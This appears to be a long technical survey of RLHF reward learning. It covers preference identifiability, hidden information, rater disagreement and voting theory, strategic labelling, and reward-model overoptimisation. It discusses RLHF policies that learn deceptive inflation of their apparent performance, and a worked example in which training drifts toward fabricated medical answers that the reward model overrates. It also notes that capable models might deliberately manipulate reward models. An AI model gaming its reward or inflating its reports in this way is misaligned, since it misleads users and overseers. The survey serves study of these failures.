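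Error-free choices can even leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose one route always earns a delivery robot a reward of 1, while another earns it 3 or 0 with equal probability. The second route is better because it averages 1.5. If the first route earned 2 instead, it would be better, but error-free raters would make the same choices because the order of the three outcomes would not change. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise avoid this problem because the frequency of mistakes shows how large each gap in reward is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage relies heavily on raters making mistakes in the assumed pattern.

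Raters never see steps that can't happen in the training environment, so the reward for those steps can take any value. This does no harm while the environment stays the same. But if developers reuse the reward in an environment where those steps do happen, its scores for them depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. The paper proves that the problem is worse for rewards inferred from expert demonstrations. If an action's consequences differ between the two environments, its expected reward under the learned function can take any value.

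### Answers and features that raters never separate

When a chatbot gives one answer per prompt, unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model determine the reward up to an added constant, but only among answers linked by a chain of comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, notes that this limit carries over from classical choice models to RLHF.

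Suppose that on questions about medicines, raters compare full answers with full answers and refusals with refusals, but never a full answer with a refusal. Adding the same number to the reward of every refusal then leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Say the base policy refuses 20% of the time and the rewards are otherwise equal. At η = 10, adding 1 to the reward of every refusal produces a policy that refuses 99.98% of the time, while subtracting 1 produces one that refuses about once in 88,000 attempts, even though both rewards fit the data equally well. Developers who notice this gap can easily fix it by having raters compare some full answers with refusals.

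Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, comparisons identify a linear reward's weights only along directions that affect the difference in reward between the compared answers. Suppose that in every pair, the answer with one more source is also 100 words longer, and that we infer from raters' choices that the source and the extra words are worth 1 together. The source could be worth 1 and the words 0, the source 0 and the words 1, or the source 2 and the words −1. The trained policy can add 100 words of padding without a source, and the learned reward for that padding could be 0, 1 or −1.

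### Facts the rater could not see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider raters who see only part of what happened. These raters form a belief about the rest and choose based on that belief.

Suppose a coding agent installs software and the rater reads only its closing report. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Nine out of ten clean reports, those that show no errors, follow a success, so the rater values any clean report at 0.9. The learned reward is then 0.9 for a failure hidden behind a clean report and 0 for a failure that the report discloses. More comparisons from the same kind of rater would only confirm both values. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), makes extra effort to justify itself to the rater (overjustification),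 or does both.

Developers who know exactly what raters saw can try to correct for it. In some cases the raters' choices then determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, but in other realistic cases an ambiguity remains that no amount of feedback can remove. In the example, the choices show only that 0.9 times the value of a success plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure equals 0.9, which would also be true if a success were worth 2 and a hidden failure −9.

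The system that learns the reward may also have a faulty model of something it can't observe, such as what a user is trying to do. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives a bound on the resulting error. More comparisons shrink part of that bound, but they don't remove the part that comes from the faulty model.

### What the rater expects the model to do

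A rater compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a quick road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other, it takes a slow road inland. The cliff road is better if the trained car can repeat the drive without slipping. A rater who picks the inland road may care a great deal about safety or may expect the trained car to drive clumsily, and the comparison doesn't show which.

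*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that preferences depend on what raters believe the model can do. Its preference model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved as the rater expects.

One experiment used simulated raters to test how wrong beliefs about an agent's mistakes affect training. The agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and took random actions at a fixed rate. When it never acted randomly, raters who knew this trained it to an average return of 7.92, compared with 1.71 to 3.49 for raters who expected mistakes. When half its actions were random, raters with the correct belief got −7.36, and raters who thought it never acted randomly got −8.45. At a 10% rate, however, raters who wrongly assumed it made no mistakes did better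 than raters with the correct belief, 3.11 to 1.47.

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants and kept 46 in each of three groups after attention checks and balancing. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and the third watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more careful. Those who had seen the crash favoured the careful clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had watched no video first. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, a single video shifted the labels, though it seems unlikely to have changed how much people value safety.

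Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters unfiltered runs of the current policy before they judge it. They warn that a developer could steer the labels by showing raters selected clips instead.

### What the pretrained network supplies

A reward model outputs a number even where the comparisons don't determine the reward. Because the model is initialized from a language model, its pretraining may partly influence that number.

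*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models as a possible response, and found biases toward certain identity groups. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced one kind of bias to pretraining. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. One built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

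The researchers put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models and sorted the words with lists that psychologists use. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "family". On average, the ten top-scoring words of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The same difference appeared in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, before any training on preferences.

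To isolate the cause, they trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third network, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method is designed to preserve the base network's language abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

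Part of the gap therefore came from a shortage of data. The tests also use one-word answers, which comparisons probably tell us least about, since raters seldom judge such answers to questions like these. But a trained policy constantly scores answers outside the familiar range, and pretraining influences it through both the base policy π₀ and the reward r.

### When people disagree

The problems described so far would arise with a single rater. Having many raters creates another problem, even if they see everything and compare every pair.

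Suppose two groups of people compare answers X and Y. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with rater sharpness β = 20. A person with utilities u(X) and u(Y) therefore picks X with probability σ(20·(u(X) − u(Y))).

| Group | Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for X | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 88% |
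| Strong preference for Y | 40% | 0 | 1 | almost 0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.36 on average | 0.70 on average | 53% |

X wins 52.8% of the comparisons, although Y's average utility is nearly twice as high. A reward model fitted to the pooled data therefore scores X higher by log(0.528/0.472), or about 0.11. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, training at η = 10 raises X's share of answers from 50% to 76% and lowers average utility from 0.53 to 0.44.

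Nobody could detect the mistake from the pooled data, because a population in which everyone rates X 0.006 above Y would also pick X 53% of the time, and in that population X is the better answer.

Less consistent raters would have given a better result. At β = 10, members of the larger group pick X only 73% of the time, while the smaller group still nearly always picks Y, so X wins 44% of comparisons. X wins a majority only when β exceeds about 16. When raters choose with some randomness, a mild preference produces a more even split than a strong one, but this difference nearly disappears when raters are very consistent.

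*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. In one of its examples, students from low-income families care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Because these students are a minority, preference learning gives their strong interest too little weight.

### Fitting one reward amounts to a Borda count

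The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. Equivalently, it uses the share of comparisons that the option wins against opponents drawn from the field. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to pooled comparisons gives the same ranking, and the reason is short. Let μ(y) be the frequency with which answer y enters a comparison, with the two answers in each pair drawn independently. At the minimum of the loss, its slope is zero for every answer x, which means

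Σ μ(y) · σ( r(x) − r(y) ) = Σ μ(y) · P(x beats y)

with both sums running over all answers y. The right-hand side is x's Borda score. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

As in a Borda count, the order of two answers can depend on which other answers raters saw. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and that all five choose without error. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and every time against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward. If developers leave C out of the data, A gets a higher reward than B.

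*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to the impression that some models give a "safe average" of opinion, because Borda favours consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement. That may be a reasonable compromise, since B could easily have the higher average utility in the example with five raters.

### How much average utility is at stake

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves. They take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons. In the example above, a policy that always gives X has a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

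Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 20. A population like the one in their proof shows why. At β = 20, let 9% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 91% give the special answer 0 and all others 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits the vote almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's strong preference counts for no more than many faint ones. The special answer has ten times the average utility of any other, but a method that sees only coin flips can do no better than guess.

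RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, its worst-case distortion is at most D² (100 when β = 20) and, for large β, at least about β. With a limit on KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The exponential case needs three answers. Suppose that β = 10 and that one user in 5,000 gives answer b a utility of 1 and answers a and c a utility of 0, while everyone else gives a 0.1, b 0 and c 1. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few users strongly prefer it. If c appears in comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. If the base policy also almost never produces c, the KL limit prevents RLHF from making c common. RLHF then favours b over a, even though b's average utility is 0.0002 and a's is about 0.1.

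This construction relies on raters mostly comparing answers that the base policy rarely gives, whereas standard RLHF draws the compared answers from the base policy. Gölz and colleagues leave the standard case open, apart from the lower bound of about β. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a sequel by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The distribution of pairs matters in general, because RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed β if developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of independently.

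### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with comparisons between policies. The goal is a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the same KL limit. This is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

Its distortion is at most D, the best guarantee possible, whatever the base policy, the KL limit or the choice of pairs. The proof is simple. The Nash policy π wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival, including π*, the policy with the highest average utility U. Gölz and colleagues show that the win rate minus one half is at most

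β · ( ¼ · U(π) − ℓ · U(π*) ), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Since this must be zero or more, U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

At β = 20, however, the guarantee is only a tenth of the achievable average utility. Nash learning also gets the example with X and Y wrong, because X wins 53% of comparisons and the Nash policy therefore favours X. The method needs a predicted win rate for every pair of answers instead of one score per answer, and training must find an equilibrium instead of a maximum. Where preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the Nash policy chooses among the three at random.

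### When raters exaggerate

The theory so far assumes that every choice is honest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that raters who choose with some randomness can gain by overstating their preferences. In their model, the deployed system chooses between answers with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. On average, its effect on people's welfare is the same as if it picked a random rater for each question and copied that rater's choice.

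In the running example, the 60% with a mild preference pick X 88% of the time. If they always picked X, its share would rise from 53% to 60%. They would each gain slightly, but average utility would fall from 0.52 to 0.50. The 40% can't exaggerate in response, because they already pick Y almost every time. Exaggeration therefore helps people with weak preferences at the expense of people with strong ones. The theorem also shows that a rater always gains a little more by exaggerating further, so there is no best report.

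The incentive disappears in the limit where raters choose without error. Their picks then carry no information about how strong their preferences are, and in the paper's model each rater's best strategy is to label honestly. This conclusion is specific to that model, in which the system copies choice frequencies, and does not cover training that pushes hard towards the highest reward.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) let raters report any preferences they like. They find that under one existing method for combining raters' rewards, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. They prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best average welfare. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting,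 which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

Their own proposal removes the incentive to lie only approximately. It fits a separate reward to each rater, takes the median of each weight across raters, and allows for the uncertainty in the estimates. Under added assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks towards zero as each rater supplies more comparisons, but the loss of welfare does so only if the number of raters grows as well. Each rater's comparisons must also cover every policy, not only the best one, and according to the bound, the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than the square of the number of raters. These theorems do not establish how often hired raters label strategically, which is an empirical question.

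### Asking for more than a comparison

Judgements of single answers provide information that comparisons lack. If the chance that a user called an answer acceptable equalled its utility for that user, X would get 36% approval and Y 70%, so counting approvals would rank them correctly. Gölz and colleagues attribute the information lost in comparisons to the curve of the logistic function, which gives strong preferences less than their full weight.

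*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops this idea for a model in which an answer's utility follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot identify both, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the win rates unchanged. Two anchors can. An anchor is the probability that the answer's utility exceeds a fixed threshold. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores that correspond to the two probabilities, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, then

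s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, if an answer clears a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so both r and s are about 1.

The drawback is that raters must apply the thresholds consistently, which Ziegler and colleagues' raters struggled to do with absolute scores. Average ratings also mean little if one person gives 0.6 where another gives 0.9. Estimates of preference strength are of more limited help. *ResponseRank* uses them to learn from fewer comparisons, but its utilities are still determined only up to an added constant, as under the Bradley-Terry model.

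### Telling raters apart

Developers can also keep track of who made each choice. With enough comparisons from one person, the Bradley-Terry model recovers that person's utilities up to a constant and a scale. In the running example, each member of the larger group would favour X by 2, and each member of the smaller group would favour Y by 20, so the average favours Y by 6.8. No real dataset could measure a gap of 20, which corresponds to one dissenting choice in almost 500 million, but any estimate above 3 for the smaller group would put Y first. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally careful, so a careless rater with strong feelings would look indifferent and lose influence.

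Separate estimates for each person also make it possible to protect individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of each of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, then calculated everyone's welfare under several ways of combining those preferences. Ordinary RLHF and maximising average welfare both left some people worse off than choosing between answers at random would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the minimum rose. A small number of people accounted for most of that loss.

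This requires many labels from each person and a set of features that captures what people care about. The researchers used 15 features and do not suggest that 15 would be enough in practice. Someone also has to choose the floors and decide how much weight each person gets. In ordinary RLHF, the choice of who labels the data already sets such weights implicitly.

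## What happens when a model is pushed harder towards the learned reward?

Scarce data, facts that raters can't see and disagreement between raters all cause errors in the learned reward. Mild training towards it still usually helps, because most responses with a high learned reward are good. As the optimisation pressure η increases, the average learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward may stall or fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

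### Why high scores contain flattering errors

Write an answer's learned reward as its true reward u plus an error e:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + e(x, y)

An answer can score highly because it is good or because its error flatters it, so selecting for high scores selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which u and e are independent and follow normal distributions. An answer that scores s above the average then has a true reward that is, on average, only

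s · Var(u) / ( Var(u) + Var(e) )

above the average. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is error. But the fraction is always positive, so harder selection would still raise the true reward. For the true reward to fall, the errors must depend on the answers in a more damaging way. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers are always better. It scores ever longer answers ever higher, including lengths at which extra words no longer help.

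The exponential formula for the ideal policy gives an exact condition for a fall. As η increases,

average r changes at the rate Var(r)

average u changes at the rate Cov(u, r) = Var(u) + Cov(u, e)

where the variances and covariances are over the answers that the policy currently gives. A variance is never negative, so the learned reward never falls. The true reward falls once the worse answers have errors so flattering that u and r are negatively correlated.

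Suppose a model can give a vague, sound or fabricated answer to a medical question, and the true rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The reward model scores the vague and sound answers correctly but gives the fabricated one a 2 because it looks well researched.

| η | Vague | Sound | Fabricated | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
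| 0 | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 46% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 10% | 84.5% | 5.7% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1% | 66.1% | 32.8% | 1.32 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.99 | −0.97 | 6.8 |

Up to about η = 3, training mostly replaces vague answers with sound ones. After that, it mostly replaces sound answers with fabrications.

Ordinary tests of the reward model would barely detect the problem. On answers from the base policy, it misorders about one pair in 500, and its mean squared error is 0.009. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a small average error under the base policy does not guarantee a good trained policy, because the exponential formula amplifies errors where the reward is high. The paper studies a two-layer network that learns from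 normally distributed inputs. In its bounds, a larger η brings the policy closer to the best answers but also magnifies the harm from imperfect learning, so only a limited range of η is safe.

When a model is pushed harder towards an imperfect reward, the true reward can follow patterns other than a rise and then a fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an analysis of selection methods in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

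### The first systematic measurement

Measuring this curve with human raters would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the winner, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-N, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

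The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain well:

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain declines more slowly and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

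Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in *a* mainly to the independent errors described above, and *b* mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score began to fall later. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

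The gold model makes the experiment affordable but leaves out errors in the raters' judgements. If people prefer answers that only look correct, a gold model trained on their choices also scores those answers highly, and the gold score keeps rising as the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their results to more capable models that might deliberately manipulate the reward model.

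Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

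### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. It contains a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Developers collect M comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards, and the trained policy may use the results in any way it likes as long as its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its average true reward can then exceed the base policy's by at most

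σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K comes from the rarity of very good responses. Under the base policy, the chosen response's reward is a random draw, and responses z standard deviations above the mean make up roughly a fraction e^(−z²/2) of all draws. Concentrating on them therefore costs about z²/2 nats. To make this exact, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality from information theory, which implies that for every t > 0

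gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence.

The part with M arises because the comparisons cover few responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so picking an uncompared one gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than choose the best relevant one. The highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. The same minimisation over t, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives the limit σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

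If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2σ. Three million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.6σ. If one response in a thousand is relevant, the limit is 3.6σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with three million.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset can come close to this limit. Developers choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so M = 300,000 comparisons would rank 774 responses. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the best achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Random errors in the labels do not change this result, provided they follow the Bradley-Terry model. The practical advice is to let the divergence K grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

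This limits how much the true reward can improve, but doesn't explain why it falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this model, the average learned and true rewards are equal for any policy, so overoptimisation never happens. Real reward models also use raters' comparisons to score other, similar responses, which the assumption of independence rules out.

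Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and drew 300 pairs of responses for each, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxies to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of optimisation.

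A straight line in √(log M) fitted this peak closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for error-free labels (1 is a perfect fit) and 0.95 to 0.96 when about a third of the labels had random errors. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N and error-free labels, R² was 0.992, against 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. The data rule out anything close to proportional growth, but for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M).

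The experiment used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses to imitate the exponential formula, without any reinforcement learning. It also increased M by adding prompts, so the benefit of more comparisons includes the benefit of more varied prompts. It located each peak using the gold model, which a developer working with human raters doesn't have.

### Why the more accurate reward model may train a worse policy

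Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward varies little across the answers that the policy is likely to give. The lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times larger when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

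A perfectly accurate reward model can work poorly for training if it separates the common answers by tiny margins, while a very inaccurate one can work well. Suppose a reward model scores the best of 100 answers far above the rest but reverses the order of the other 99. It orders only 2% of pairs correctly, yet training on it can find the best answer quickly. The same reward model can also work well for one policy and poorly for another, because each policy gives different answers. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could produce better results than training on the true reward.

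Errors in the reward also differ in how much they matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse training by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest case, each answer has its own score (a logit) that determines its probability, and training changes this score at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − average r )

An answer whose reward is below the average becomes less likely, and how far below makes little difference, so most errors in the rewards of bad answers are harmless. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect at first, because the rate at which an answer's probability changes includes that probability as a factor. This guarantee covers only a limited training time, and how rare the answer must be grows exponentially with that time. A rare fabrication takes over in the table above because the table shows the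 end point of training at each η.

Some reward model errors speed up training. Suppose the base policy gives a poor answer with probability 0.60, a mediocre one with 0.39 and an excellent one with 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.205, so the mediocre answer's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.39 × 0.295, or 0.115, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.795, or 0.008. Training moves mainly towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can remain stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer 0, that answer's logit falls from the start and the excellent answer's rises.

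Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Their theorems assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network.

### Judges that reason before they choose

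Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds on creative writing. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while "answer-only" judges give only the verdict. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It picked the higher-voted story in 79% of new pairs.

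The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the answer-only judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. Based on the gold judge's verdicts, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Between the peak and the end of training, policies trained by thinking judges lost 130 points on average, and those trained by answer-only judges lost 60.

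More training could also make a judge less useful for training a policy. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

It isn't clear that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family as the answer-only judges, and its ratings may resemble theirs. When Raychev and colleagues used another language model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only story in 42, which is consistent with no difference. The stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line.

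### Combining several reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If k reward models have independent errors, averaging divides the error variance by k. In the simple case where the true reward and each model's error are normally distributed with equal variances, averaging five reward models instead of using one would raise the genuine share of an apparent gain from one half to five sixths.

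Ensembles help less when their reward models make the same mistakes, as they may if they learn from the same raters or start from the same pretrained network. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, the genuine share can't exceed two thirds, however many models developers add. An ensemble would not help with the fabricated medical answer if every member overrated it. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues note in the title of one that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking".

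### Stopping early

Developers can also end training before the true reward falls. A KL penalty may have much the same effect as stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the base policy but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Developers can't tell from the learned reward when to stop training, because it keeps rising after quality peaks. They need a separate measure of quality, such as new human comparisons of several saved versions of the policy. The best stopping point also varies. With the same thinking judge, Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and their 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130.

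Stopping too soon also misses possible gains. When Raychev and colleagues raised η from 10 to 500 with an answer-only judge, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Even a perfectly timed stop doesn't prevent all the damage. In the medical example, the policy with nearly the highest true reward still fabricates 5.7% of its answers, up from 0.1%.

### Refitting the reward model during training

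Standard RLHF fits the reward model once, to answers from the base policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model that can't represent raters' preferences exactly will fit them best on the answers that are common in its training data. As the policy moves away from those answers, the reward model is no longer the best available fit for the answers the policy gives, even if it was trained on unlimited comparisons.

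The direct solution is to refit the reward model to new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Refitting would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from independent errors.

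Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. Each comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the base policy to give those two answers. Each time they refit the reward model, they also start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the base policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a gold model scored the output of a 1-billion-parameter policy above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, the rates were 70.4% with their method and 57.0% with standard PPO.

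Much of this gain may come from moving the KL penalty. In a single set of runs, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the penalty moved won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014.

### Using the correlation between learned and true reward

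Another approach starts from an assumption about how well the learned reward tracks the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the two have a known correlation ρ across the base policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward with that correlation. They prove that the policy's true reward exceeds the base policy's by at least

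ρ·S − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − S² )

Here S is the policy's average learned reward. The learned and true rewards are each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures the distance between the policy π and the base policy π₀. For a chatbot that gives one answer, it is the average of ( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )² over the base policy's answers, minus 1.

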